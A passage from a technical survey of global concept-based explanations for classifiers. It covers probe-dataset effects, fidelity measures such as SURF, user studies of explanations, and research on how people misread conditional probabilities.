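P(wolf | snow) is stable because the classifier treats a snowy photograph the same way however many others there are. P(snow | wolf) also depends on how common snow is, and Bayes' rule gives 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.18 = 0.50. P(wolf | forest) falls because only 80 of the 260 forest photographs now contain snow, compared with 400 of 500 before. The top concepts also changed with the probe dataset in the hockey arena example from Ramaswamy and colleagues.

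In general, the probability of a label given some concepts is stable if those concepts cover everything that affects the label and has changed in frequency. A probability isn't stable just because it is of a label given a concept. P(wolf | forest) has that form and can still change, and so can P(wolf | snow). Suppose the 10 per cent of snowy photographs labelled husky are those in which the animal wears a collar. If 40 per cent of the snowy photographs in a new dataset showed collars, P(wolf | snow) would drop from 0.90 to 0.60.

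Results obtained by intervening also depend on the dataset. In the last row of the table, the level falls from 0.50 to 0.18 because fewer photographs contain snow, although the effect of forest is still zero. When an effect differs between groups, its average can also change with the proportion of each group in the dataset. In the CelebA experiment, adding grey hair changed the label from young to old for 58.0 per cent of 519 men and 18.1 per cent of 986 women. The overall figure was 31.8 per cent, but it would have been 38 per cent with equal numbers of men and women.

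If users know how common the concepts are in the photographs they care about, they can correct the answers by reweighting. The original photographs can represent the warmer region if each snowy one has a weight of 0.10/0.50 = 0.2 and each snowless one has a weight of 0.90/0.50 = 1.8. The forest photographs then have a total weight of 400 × 0.2 + 100 × 1.8 = 260, and those labelled wolf have a total weight of 360 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.8 = 90. The correct probability is therefore 90/260 ≈ 0.35.

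Reweighting reduces precision. To go from the warmer region back to the original mix, each of the 100 snowy photographs would have to count as five. The 1,000 weighted photographs would then give about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, by a standard approximation. Weights cannot make up for a combination that is missing from the data, and they correct only for concepts that someone has recorded. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* suggests a related correction, which is to rebalance its causal model with knowledge about the general population. The model implies that about three quarters of people never go grey at any age, because grey hair is rare in CelebA.

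### Does the fitted model match the classifier?

When there are many concepts, the probabilities come from a fitted model, which may be wrong even about the photographs it was fitted to. The most common measure of fidelity is agreement on labels. Researchers should compute it on new inputs, since a model can memorise the inputs it was fitted to.

A model can often match the classifier's labels and still give wrong probabilities. In the running example, naive Bayes and the correct Bayesian network both choose wolf whenever there is snow and husky otherwise, so both match the classifier for 90 per cent of the photographs. But naive Bayes gives P(wolf | snow, no forest) as 0.76 instead of 0.90, and across all photographs its probabilities are off by 0.08 on average. A user who plans to ask about probabilities should compare the model's answers with counts from new photographs, at least when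 enough of them meet the question's conditions.

Kumar and Ahuja give a definition of faithfulness that covers all these measures. They use some rule to estimate the classifier's outputs from the explanation of each input, then average the difference from the real outputs. The score therefore depends on both the rule and the measure of difference. They object that earlier measures used complicated rules, such as rebuilding the network's activations from the concepts and running the rest of the network on them, which a reader can't do mentally. The earlier rules also ignored the importance scores in the explanation, and the measures covered only one class.

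Their own measure, SURF, uses a weighted sum. If cₖ is the amount of concept k found in the activations and αₖ is the importance of that concept for a class, then the estimated score for the class is

α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_K c_K.

SURF compares the explanation's estimated scores with the classifier's real scores for every class. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and computes half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the amount of probability the explanation puts on different classes than the classifier does. If the classifier gives wolf 0.9 and husky 0.1, and the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, the error is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3.

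### A test with random concepts

Measures of fidelity also need testing. Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, made from the weights of a network's last layer. They then replaced its importance scores with random numbers, and finally made the concepts random as well. The error should be zero for the perfect explanation and then grow. The table gives the probability error for each measure, averaged over ten runs on a classifier of object photographs.

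| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importance | Random importance and concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| Rebuild the activations | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| Rebuild them with an extra trained network | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

Only SURF behaved as it should. Measuring how well the activations were rebuilt could not detect random importance scores, because that measure doesn't use the scores. The extra network made completely random explanations look better than perfect ones. Label agreement was also misleading, because under SURF's own rule it was still 97.5 per cent with random importance scores.

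Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF on seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class, and judged none of them faithful. The best, a sparse autoencoder, had a probability error of 0.195 on the object photographs, and the other six had errors between 0.384 and 0.932. Five of the seven methods still matched the classifier's label for more than 90 per cent of the photographs. In a test on estimating people's ages, the sparse autoencoder was off by 3.67 years on average.

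One reason they give is that most of the methods look for a class's concepts only in pictures of that class. Concepts found only in pictures of wolves may describe wolves well but give a poor estimate of the score for wolf when the picture shows a husky. Using more concepts did not reliably help. Only two methods kept improving as the number of concepts grew, and their gains levelled off.

SURF's result depends on treating importance scores as weights in a sum. CRAFT, for example, measures importance by how sensitive the output is to a concept, which may not work as a weight. CRAFT's probability error was 0.878, although it matched the label 90.6 per cent of the time, and part of that error may come from scores on the wrong scale. Scale can't explain all of the error, because CRAFT's ranking of all the classes had almost no correlation with the classifier's (0.068). Kumar and Ahuja defend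 the simple sum on the grounds that a reader has to be able to work out the output from the explanation. SURF also covers only the last layer of a network and does not test conditional probabilities.

A model fitted to an occurrence table can be tested in a similar way, by shuffling the snow column among the photographs and refitting the model. Shuffling breaks the column's link with the label, so a useful measure should get much worse. In the original dataset, agreement on labels falls from 0.90 to 0.74 because the refitted model can still use the forest column, and it falls to 0.50 when that column is shuffled too. In the warmer region, agreement falls only from 0.90 to 0.82 whether one or both columns are shuffled, because a model that has learned nothing can reach 0.82 by always answering husky.

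## Experiments on whether global explanations help people

An explanation can match a classifier closely and still be of no use to the person reading it. Researchers therefore also test explanations on people. They measure four main outcomes:

- Preference: which explanation people like best, or whether they say it helped.
- Recognition: whether people can see what the examples of a concept have in common, and can spot the concept in a new input.
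- Forward simulation: whether people can predict the classifier's label for an input, even when that label is wrong.
- Fault detection: whether people discover that the classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as snow.

### How the outcomes come apart

In the running example, people can recognise snow and forest equally well, but only snow affects the label. People tell wolves from huskies by the muzzle and ears, so an explanation that named those features would probably please more readers than one that named snow, even though it would be false.

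Forward simulation and fault detection can differ just as much. The classifier mislabelled 60 of the 500 huskies. Since it used the label wolf 500 times, it must also have mislabelled 60 wolves, so its accuracy is 88 per cent. Someone who recognises every animal and assumes the classifier is always right will correctly predict 880 of the 1,000 labels. Someone who has learned to ignore the animal and look for snow will correctly predict 900. Only the second person knows about the fault, but an experiment could easily miss a difference of two percentage points.

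Of the 120 mistakes, the first person predicts none and the second predicts 104 (54 huskies in snow and 50 wolves without snow). The result of a forward simulation experiment therefore depends heavily on which photographs the researchers choose.

People can also predict labels without understanding the classifier if the explanation reveals the label. If every photograph came with a note such as "snow: strong evidence for wolf", readers would predict nearly every label correctly, but might do no better than before on a photograph without one.

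### Asking people whether an explanation helped

In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) asked 21 volunteers to rate explanations of eight predictions. For each picture, a program finds the five filters that contributed most to the label. A language model then names the concept that each filter responds to, explains its role and writes a summary. In 75 per cent of their answers, the volunteers agreed that the summary helped them understand the prediction. They found the explanation of the most relevant concept useful 92 per cent of the time, but each of the other four only 56 to 58 per cent of the time.

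These ratings don't show that anyone understood the network better, because the volunteers made no predictions and there was no comparison group. A high rating could even be a bad sign, as an example in the paper suggests. One of the filters behind the label "cheeseburger" responded to wooden sticks and matchsticks, and in the example picture it responded to French fries. The language model's explanation was that fries are shaped like sticks and often come with cheeseburgers. That may be right, but it makes an odd concept sound sensible when a reader looking for faults might have wanted to investigate it.

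Ibrahim and colleagues showed 55 credit modelling practitioners two global explanations of a network that makes credit decisions. One came from their own method, GAM, which groups similar local explanations, and the other from an earlier method that selects a few representative ones. Asked which explanation gave a more intuitive idea of how to improve the model, the practitioners split almost equally among GAM, the earlier method and no preference.

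### Recognising the concepts

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) describes a typical recognition test. Each of 72 people answered 18 questions, in which they picked out the intruder among five pictures, chose a picture that belonged with four others, or named a concept in one or two words. In one question, the four pictures all showed corals. A person could answer it correctly without knowing which labels the model gives to corals, or whether corals affect its labels at all.

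In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a similar test for text. Their classifier, ECO-Concept, learns its own concepts during training, and a language model checks whether it can summarise each one and find it again in new texts. Participants looked for the intruder among four texts, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Across seven datasets, their accuracy was 0.70 to 0.90 with ECO-Concept's concepts and 0.35 to 0.85 with concepts from three other methods.

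In *User‐guided global explanations for deep image recognition*, Hamidi‐Haines, Qi and colleagues (2021) studied people who build a global explanation themselves. As in the 2018 study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, participants sorted the image regions that influenced a network's predictions into concepts. The explanation gives the frequency of each "recognition reason", a small set of concepts behind a prediction. On two recognition tasks, participants produced a small number of concepts that were sufficient for the explanation, and their concepts agreed with each other's to a significant degree.

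This agreement matters because a global explanation is not very informative if it depends mainly on who named the concepts. But these results concern the people who make an explanation, and don't show that someone who reads "eye alone, 88 per cent" can predict the network's labels any better.

### Predicting whether a network will answer "zebra"

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, compared people given a global explanation with people given none. They showed 40 pictures selected from the internet to 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners. For each picture, participants said whether they would call it a zebra and whether they expected an image network to do so.

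Everyone received some basic information, including the network's 1,000 classes, training pictures of zebras, the network's accuracy and three of its predictions. The 78 people were divided as follows:

- 27 received no explanation.
- 28 received a global explanation with scores for how much six concepts matter to the label zebra. The concepts were animal, striped, savannah, four-legged, horse shape and colour.
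- 23 received the global explanation and also a local score for each concept in each picture.

To compute a local score, the method compares the picture with an uninformative one, such as a blank image. It estimates how much of the change in the network's output comes from moving in the concept's direction in activation space. The concept's global score is the average of its local scores over many pictures.

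The table gives the share of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly. A picture counts as disputed if fewer than 80 per cent of participants agreed on whether it showed a zebra.

| | No explanation | Global | Global and local |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 40 pictures | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Network agreed with people (19) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Network disagreed with people (11) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
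| Disputed pictures (10) | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The global explanation didn't help, and Schrouff and colleagues suggest that it might have hurt slightly (p = 0.03, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The evidence for harm is weak. The last three rows aren't quite consistent with the first, since averaging them, weighted by the number of pictures, gives 0.66, 0.65 and 0.78. With those averages, the harm almost disappears, but the large gain from adding local scores remains.

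The local scores also made participants agree more about what the network would answer. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, average agreement between pairs of participants was 0.35 without an explanation, 0.28 with the global explanation, and 0.60 with the global explanation and the local scores.

It is unclear how much of this gain comes from understanding. The method computes a picture's local scores from the network's response to that same picture, so the scores can reveal the answer. In a simple case with two classes, the last layer and a neutral starting point, Schrouff and colleagues' formulas show that a concept that affects the output has a positive score exactly when the network answers yes. With 1,000 classes the relation is less direct. But in the paper's example question, which showed a cross between a zebra and a donkey, every concept scored zero and the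 network's answer was "not zebra".

For pictures on which the network disagreed with people, however, accuracy rose only from 0.68 to 0.74, which was not statistically significant. If the scores simply revealed the label, accuracy should have risen just as much for these pictures as for the others. Some participants doubted that the list of concepts was complete and wondered whether scores of zero meant "not zebra", which may have limited their improvement.

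No group received local scores alone, so the experiment can't show whether the global explanation contributed anything to the 0.82. Some participants reported using the two together, giving a local score more weight if the concept was important globally.

### Predicting the label of a text

Sun and colleagues also tested forward simulation on beer reviews and news articles. Participants saw an explanation of the classifier's output for a text, guessed the output and rated their confidence.

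| | Beer: accuracy | Beer: confidence | News: accuracy | News: confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 0.808 | 4.52 | 0.708 | 4.44 |
| Cockatiel | 0.967 | 4.13 | 0.833 | 4.50 |
| Concept-Shap | 0.833 | 4.22 | 0.783 | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.950 | 4.28 | 0.783 | 4.23 |
| ECO-Concept | 0.983 | 4.45 | 0.867 | 4.55 |

Every method improved accuracy. Sun and colleagues conclude that their explanations help people understand the model's behaviour and trust its predictions. But participants saw an explanation of the output they had to guess, so these results have the same problem as the local zebra scores. Their method's lead over the others is also small. All the accuracies with explanations are multiples of 1/60, so there were probably 60 answers per method. If so, the difference between 0.983 and 0.967 is one correct answer.

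The table is more useful as evidence that confidence, recognition and accuracy don't always go together. For beer reviews, people without an explanation were the most confident and the least accurate. Recognising concepts also didn't reliably indicate how well people could predict the classifier's outputs. In the intruder test on beer reviews, participants scored about the same with ProtoTEx's concepts (0.50) as with Concept-Shap's (0.48), yet they predicted 95 per cent of the outputs with ProtoTEx and 83 per cent with Concept-Shap.

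### Ticking off concepts in a picture

To use a global explanation on a new picture, a reader has to see which concepts the picture contains. In a study published at CVPR in 2023, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how well people do this. Their explanation is a logistic regression fitted to a scene classifier's labels, with a weight for each concept and class. In their bedroom example, bed has a weight of +4.2, coffee table −1.5 and sofa −1.3. Together, the three add 1.4 to the bedroom score, but a reader who overlooks the bed would subtract 2.8 instead.

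The participants were 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Most knew little about machine learning. Each saw ten pictures and chose which of four scene labels the classifier had given each one. Some had a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they saw in the picture, while the interface updated each label's score. The others saw ten example pictures for each label instead of a list of concepts.

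| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of present concepts that people ticked | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Labels predicted correctly | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer little or no advantage over examples. But results varied widely between participants, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. If the four groups were about the same size, the 95 per cent interval for the difference between 8 concepts and examples runs from about −9 to +18 points, so concepts could have a moderate advantage or a disadvantage. Guessing would give 25 per cent, but every group received some explanation, so the experiment can't show how much concepts or examples helped.

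Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the accuracies for concepts from the participants' ticks, by taking the label with the highest score, rather than from the labels the participants chose. They also used only pictures for which the correct ticks lead to the classifier's label. Someone who ticked every concept correctly would therefore have scored 100 per cent, so any lower accuracy is due to mistakes in recognising concepts.

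Such mistakes can cancel out the benefit of an accurate explanation. Suppose a reader of the wolf explanation notices snow in 72 per cent of the photographs that contain it and never sees snow where there is none. This reader correctly predicts the label for 324 of the 450 snowy photographs labelled wolf, 14 snowy photographs labelled husky in which they miss the snow, and 450 photographs without snow. The total is 788 of 1,000. Someone who had never seen the explanation and assumed the classifier was always right would predict 880 correctly. Snow is easier to spot than many household objects, so the loss would probably be smaller in practice.

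In the second half of the experiment, participants saw how the share of correctly explained predictions grows with the number of concepts, and chose the explanation they preferred. Given five options, 28 per cent chose 8 concepts, 33 per cent chose 16, 21 per cent chose 32 and only 6 per cent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32. The preferences, the time taken and the missed concepts all support a limit, but the accuracy of participants' predictions doesn't, because it hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts. The additional concepts may have had such small weights that missing them seldom changed the result.

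### The same classifier, explained with other photographs

A reader who recognises every concept can still draw the wrong conclusion if the explanation mostly reflects the probe dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one scene classifier with two such datasets, ADE20K (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures). The explanation of "corn field", like that of the hockey arena, changed considerably. Dog was one of the top five concepts with Pascal, while the top concepts with ADE20K were field, plant, sky and streetlight. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of the Pascal pictures and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20K pictures.

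Other types of explanation also varied between the two datasets. One method names single neurons after the concepts they respond to most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names with the two datasets, including one named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. Kim and colleagues' method represents concepts as directions. The two versions of a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, although both versions could detect their concepts fairly well. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the classifier's training data, but few datasets have concept labels.

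Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a correct explanation can only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class, so they also question whether a classifier could have used some of the concepts. They trained simple detectors for the concepts and compared them with the classifier by normalised average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks the right pictures first, adjusted for how common those pictures are. The median was 7.6 per cent for the concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scenes. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to detect than the bathroom itself.

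That requirement seems too strict. Suppose five fittings appear in every bathroom and nowhere else, and a network detects each one correctly 80 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote of the five detectors identifies bathrooms correctly 94 per cent of the time, so the class is easier to detect than any of the concepts it depends on. Still, a concept that a network can hardly detect is unlikely to have much influence on its label, and the low scores are a good reason to check whether it does.

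### Finding a fault

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether 27 students could detect a fault in a classifier. The researchers knew that the classifier used snow, and they counted how many students noticed. However, the explanations were local, meaning each one covered a single prediction.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran a simpler test with a global explanation. They trained a credit model on seven useful features and three columns of random noise, and removed all the feature names. They gave 55 Mechanical Turk workers a bar chart of the features' importance and asked them to remove the three least important. The workers removed the noise in 94 per cent of cases. This shows that people can find the shortest bars in a chart and that the chart correctly ranked the noise as least important. It would have been more informative to test whether people notice when a model relies heavily on something it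 should ignore. The features were also columns in a table, so the workers didn't have to recognise concepts in pictures.

*ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gave users much more freedom. The system displays the concepts that a program has found in an image network, with influence scores for single pictures, for classes and across classes. Ten people without deep learning expertise, nine of them computer science graduate students, used it in sessions averaging 86 minutes, including an introduction and a survey. They judged which concepts made sense, looked for concepts shared by similar classes, and described what the network had learned about seven kinds of vehicle. They then explored the system on their own.

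Most of the participants' ratings were positive. One participant noticed that the top concepts for a class were patches of background and said this made no sense, which is the kind of discovery a global explanation should lead to. Others got stuck on concepts they couldn't interpret. Huang and colleagues didn't score the participants' conclusions against known faults, and had no comparison group using a simpler tool.

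In one of the paper's best examples, an invented user discovers that the dataset contains tigers mislabelled as tiger cats. He finds them before looking at any concepts, by opening the pictures labelled as tiger cats that the network had classified as tigers. The concepts later help explain some of the confusion, but an ordinary table of the network's mistakes was enough to reveal the labelling error.

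### Which studies tested a global explanation

The table lists the studies in which people saw or made an explanation of a classifier, apart from Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment.

| Study | Explanation | Outcome | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schrouff and colleagues | Global, with or without local scores | Predicted labels | No explanation |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Global weights applied to single pictures | Predicted labels, preference | Example pictures |
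| Ibrahim and colleagues | Global | Removing noise, preference | Another global method, for preference only |
| Huang and colleagues | Global and local | Ratings and comments | None |
| Hamidi‐Haines and colleagues | Global, made by participants | Agreement on concepts | Other participants |
| Sun and colleagues | One text at a time | Predicted labels, recognition | No explanation, other methods |
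| Kůr and colleagues (LLEXICORP) | One picture at a time | Ratings | None |

Only Schrouff and colleagues compared people who had a global explanation with people who had none, and they found no benefit. The best results for prediction come from people who had an explanation of the input in question, with or without a global one. No study of global explanations planted a fault, such as a reliance on snow, and tested whether people found it more often with the explanation than without it.

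### Were the tests unfair to global explanations?

The global explanations may have failed to help because the concepts were poor. Participants in two of the studies did complain of missing or incomprehensible concepts. But in the zebra experiment, people given local scores used the same six concepts and did much better. Poor concepts can explain the lack of benefit from the global scores only if the local scores helped mainly by giving away the answer. In the scene experiment, the concepts came from human labels, and the correct ticks always led to the right answer. Those concepts were poor only in that people often failed to see them.

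A lack of training is a more convincing explanation for the scene experiment. Its participants had only a short introduction and ten pictures. All their errors were in recognising the listed objects, so practice at this would probably have raised their accuracy. Knowledge of machine learning would have mattered less, because the interface did the arithmetic. The zebra participants averaged about six years of machine learning experience, but they had to interpret plots whose design the researchers hadn't tried to optimise. Neither experiment varied the amount of practice.

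Schrouff and colleagues reply that their task was inherently local and that many of the pictures were edge cases. This is reasonable, because readers can learn from a global explanation that stripes matter for the label zebra, but not whether the cross between a zebra and a donkey has enough of them. Similarly, knowing that P(wolf | snow) = 0.90 doesn't help anyone find the 50 snowy photographs labelled husky.

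Still, people want explanations partly so that they can predict labels for new inputs. Anyone who blames the task should also propose tasks on which a global explanation ought to help. For instance, participants could estimate how many of the next 100 forest photographs the classifier will label wolf (74), or choose which of two classifiers will work better in a region with little snow. The experiment would also need a control group that does the same tasks without an explanation.

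The choice of classifier may matter even more. People already expect a network to recognise zebras by their stripes, so they learn little from an explanation that confirms this. But most people would not expect the wolf classifier to ignore the animal. The earlier calculation suggests that a global explanation of such a classifier might help a great deal with the mistakes, and the zebra experiment provides no evidence against this.

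### No test of a model that users can query

None of these studies gave users a joint distribution over concepts and labels and let them ask conditional questions. The closest was the interface from Ramaswamy and colleagues, where ticking or unticking a concept changes the scores of four labels. Participants could have used it to find out how much the concept "bed" affects the scores, but we can't tell from the accuracies whether any did. The interface also works only from concepts to labels and shows scores instead of probabilities. ConceptExplainer lets users explore influence scores. GLARE answers typed questions, but its evaluation involved no users.

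Some of the results probably carry over to explanations that use probabilities over concepts. Someone applying P(wolf | snow, forest) to a new photograph has to recognise snow and forest in it, and will make the same kind of mistakes as the people who ticked concepts. Longer lists of conditions will take more time to check and lead to more omissions. Asking users whether they like the system, or how confident they feel, won't show whether they understand the classifier.

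Users can answer other questions without having to recognize concepts in pictures. For example, they can find out how often snow appears among huskies mistaken for wolves because the program has already recorded the concepts. The low recall in the scene experiment is therefore no reason to expect users to fail here. But they do have to think of the question, and someone who never suspects snow may never ask about it. A fair test would give one group the model and another an ordinary table of the classifier's mistakes, without telling either group what to look for.

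## How well people read conditional probabilities

A user who thinks to ask about snow can still misread the answer. In the warmer region, where only 100 of the 1,000 photographs contain snow, P(wolf | snow) is 0.90 and P(snow | wolf) is 0.50. Someone who mistakes the first figure for the second will believe that 90% of the photographs in the wolf folder show snow, when only half do.

### Two common mistakes

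Psychologists call this mistake confusion of the inverse. A related mistake, base rate neglect, is to ignore how common something was before any evidence came in.

The best-known example concerns mammograms, which are X-ray tests for breast cancer. Eddy (1982), in *Probabilistic reasoning in clinical medicine*, studied how physicians interpret them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, use a version in which 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer. The test is positive for 80 per cent of the women with cancer and 9.6 per cent of those without. The probability that a woman with a positive test has cancer is therefore

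0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078.

According to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 95 of the 100 physicians in Eddy's report put P(cancer | positive) between 70 and 80 per cent. That is close to P(positive | cancer), which is 80 per cent, so they had probably confused the two. Someone who used both the true-positive and false-positive rates and forgot only that cancer is rare would have answered 0.80/(0.80 + 0.096), or 89 per cent.

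Tversky and Kahneman's cab problem is a standard example of base rate neglect. Of 100 cabs, 15 are blue. A witness correctly identifies 12 of those 15 as blue, but also mistakes 17 of the other 85 for blue. So when the witness says a cab is blue, it is blue in 12 of 29 cases, or 41 per cent. Anyone who answers 80 per cent, the share of blue cabs the witness identifies correctly, has ignored how few cabs are blue.

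Users of a classifier could make the same mistake about forest. In the warmer region, forest appears in 90 of the 180 photographs labelled wolf (50 per cent) and in 170 of the 820 labelled husky (21 per cent). Only 90 of the 260 forest photographs (35 per cent) are labelled wolf, because the classifier labels far more photographs husky. A reader might wrongly conclude from the 50 and 21 per cent that a forest photograph will probably be labelled wolf. If the two labels were equally common, the probability would be 71 per cent.

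### Natural frequencies

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argue that people do badly on conditional probability problems partly because of how the numbers are presented. They imagine a physician who can't read and relies on memory. She has seen 1,000 people, 10 of whom had a certain disease. Eight of those 10 had a symptom, and so did 95 of the other 990. To estimate the chance that the next patient with the symptom has the disease, she only needs to calculate 8/(8 + 95). She can ignore the base rate because the counts 8 and 95 already reflect it.

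Counts of this kind are called natural frequencies. They come from dividing one sample into groups without rescaling the groups. "80 of every 100 women with cancer and 10 of every 100 without" doesn't qualify, because it rescales both groups to 100, which makes them appear to be the same size.

To test the idea, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 60 students 15 problems, including the mammogram and cab problems. Each student solved every problem in two versions, a week apart. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the result of Bayes' rule, allowing for rounding, and the student's notes showed a valid method.

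| Information given | Correct with probabilities | Correct with natural frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate and both test rates | 16% | 46% |
| Only the two figures needed | 28% | 50% |

In the second row, students read, for example, that 103 of every 1,000 women test positive and that 8 of every 1,000 have cancer and test positive.

The wrong answers are just as useful for designing explanations. When students got the base rate and both test rates as probabilities, 23 per cent of their answers were within five percentage points of the inverse probability. With natural frequencies, this fell to 12 per cent. In the shorter version, 34 per cent of the answers with natural frequencies used the whole sample as the denominator, giving 8 in 1,000 instead of 8 in 103, or were close to that figure. Counts therefore don't help much if the reader has to work out which total goes with which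 count.

A second experiment, with 15 students, included percentages of groups, such as "80% of women with cancer will get positive mammographies". Students did no better with these than with probabilities for a single person (11 and 12 per cent correct). Many explanations of classifiers use percentages of this kind, for example "the classifier labels 90 per cent of the photographs that contain snow as wolf".

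### What later studies found

Later studies also found a benefit, but it was smaller on average than in the first experiment. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined 90 comparisons from 30 papers. Overall, people did better with natural frequencies than with probabilities, but the gain was smaller when both formats came with pictures or gave only the figures needed. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report the meta-analysis's averages as 24 per cent correct with natural frequencies and 4 per cent with probabilities.

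So three quarters of people still fail. Weber and colleagues found that many participants translated the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck on the harder calculation. They suggest that students learn in school to see probabilities as the proper way to solve such problems.

Training and numerical skill also matter. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians gave the correct answer 46 per cent of the time with natural frequencies. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, Chapman and Liu (2009) studied 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were good with numbers. Pictures may help people who are not. The editorial *Improving Bayesian Reasoning* describes a study of medical patients in which grids showing natural frequencies helped those with low numeracy most.

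Most of this research tests problems with one piece of evidence and two possible conclusions, while a query about a classifier may involve several concepts and labels. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that natural frequencies also help with problems that have several pieces of evidence or more than two possible conclusions.

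### Reading an answer instead of calculating it

In all these experiments, people had to calculate a probability from other figures. A program that answers queries does the calculation for its users, so the low success rates don't show how many users would misread P(wolf | snow) = 0.90. The rates are more relevant to users who combine several answers, for example to work out P(wolf | forest) from how often forest appears under each label.

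Users who read a single answer still need to know which group it refers to, and counts can make this clear. In the warmer region, the two answers about snow become:

- Of 100 photographs with snow, 90 are labelled wolf.
- Of 180 photographs labelled wolf, 90 show snow.

The same 90 photographs appear in both sentences. A reader can see that the percentages differ because the totals do.

### What 124 people thought of a Bayesian network's explanations

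In *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín studied how members of the public respond to a Bayesian network's predictions. They recruited 124 people online, all with at least a technical or community college education and most with little experience of such networks. Participants read an introduction, watched a video and took a five-question quiz.

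In the quiz, 85 per cent knew that learning about an effect can change the probability of its cause, even though the arrow points from cause to effect. Only 65 per cent could pick out an example of a node. The most common wrong choice was "The probability that a patient has lung cancer", which confuses a variable with its probability.

Each participant then saw one of two cases from a network about car accidents. In one case, the car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8 to 55.3 per cent. Participants first saw the prediction without an explanation and rated on a five-point scale whether it was clear, was well justified and needed an explanation.

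Next, participants saw the same prediction with an explanation in words and diagrams. The method comes from *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024). It finds the paths through which the known facts affect the variable in question, ranks them by strength and describes each one step by step. In the example, one path ran from the brakes and the medical costs to the severity of the accident, and then to the damage. Participants rated whether the explanation was clear, helped them understand and increased their trust, and they had to write a comment.

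Before the analysis, Babakov and colleagues removed three people for worthless or AI-generated answers, eight for finishing in under 15 minutes and 25 for getting fewer than four quiz questions right. Most of the remaining 88 found the prediction clear and justified without an explanation, but the vast majority still wanted one. Most then rated the explanation highly on all three questions.

The study by Babakov and colleagues can't support their conclusion that the explanations significantly improved understanding and trust. It didn't measure understanding, because nobody had to answer a question about the prediction after reading the explanation. Participants rated different statements before and after the explanation, so the ratings can't be compared directly, and the paper reports no statistical test. Everyone saw the explanation second, and no control group rated the prediction twice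 without an explanation. Participants also knew from the start that the study was about a method for making predictions easier to understand, which may have encouraged favourable ratings. The quiz filter removed many of the people most likely to struggle.

The comments are more informative. Many participants wanted to know how much each fact had contributed, especially when the facts supported different predictions. Some asked where the initial probabilities came from, and some wanted to change the facts and see how the prediction changed. Several noticed a mismatch between the words and the numbers. The text described a path that "weakly raises" the probability of severe damage, while the diagram showed the large rise from all the facts together.

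### An experiment that scored the answers

Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested understanding in *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*. They randomly assigned 124 participants to receive explanations in words, explanations in colours and animations, both, or neither, and paid a bonus for each correct answer.

All three kinds of explanation helped with questions about how much a fact mattered, how it affected the target and how facts interacted. The gains ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 marks per question, where a correct answer earned one mark. These are large effects, but participants could find the answers in the explanations. For example, in one question participants had to say whether a path "greatly", "moderately" or "slightly" increased a probability, and the verbal explanation contained the phrase "greatly increases".

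Three other questions required participants to use what they had learned about the paths to work out the effect of a new fact. None of the explanations detectably improved their answers. Nyberg and colleagues attribute this to the short training. With only three questions, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

The networks in both studies described things in the world, such as car accidents and an invented skin disease, rather than a classifier. A network fitted to concepts and predicted labels describes a classifier's behavior, and users might wrongly read its arrows as facts about actual wolves and snow.

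### How to present concept probabilities

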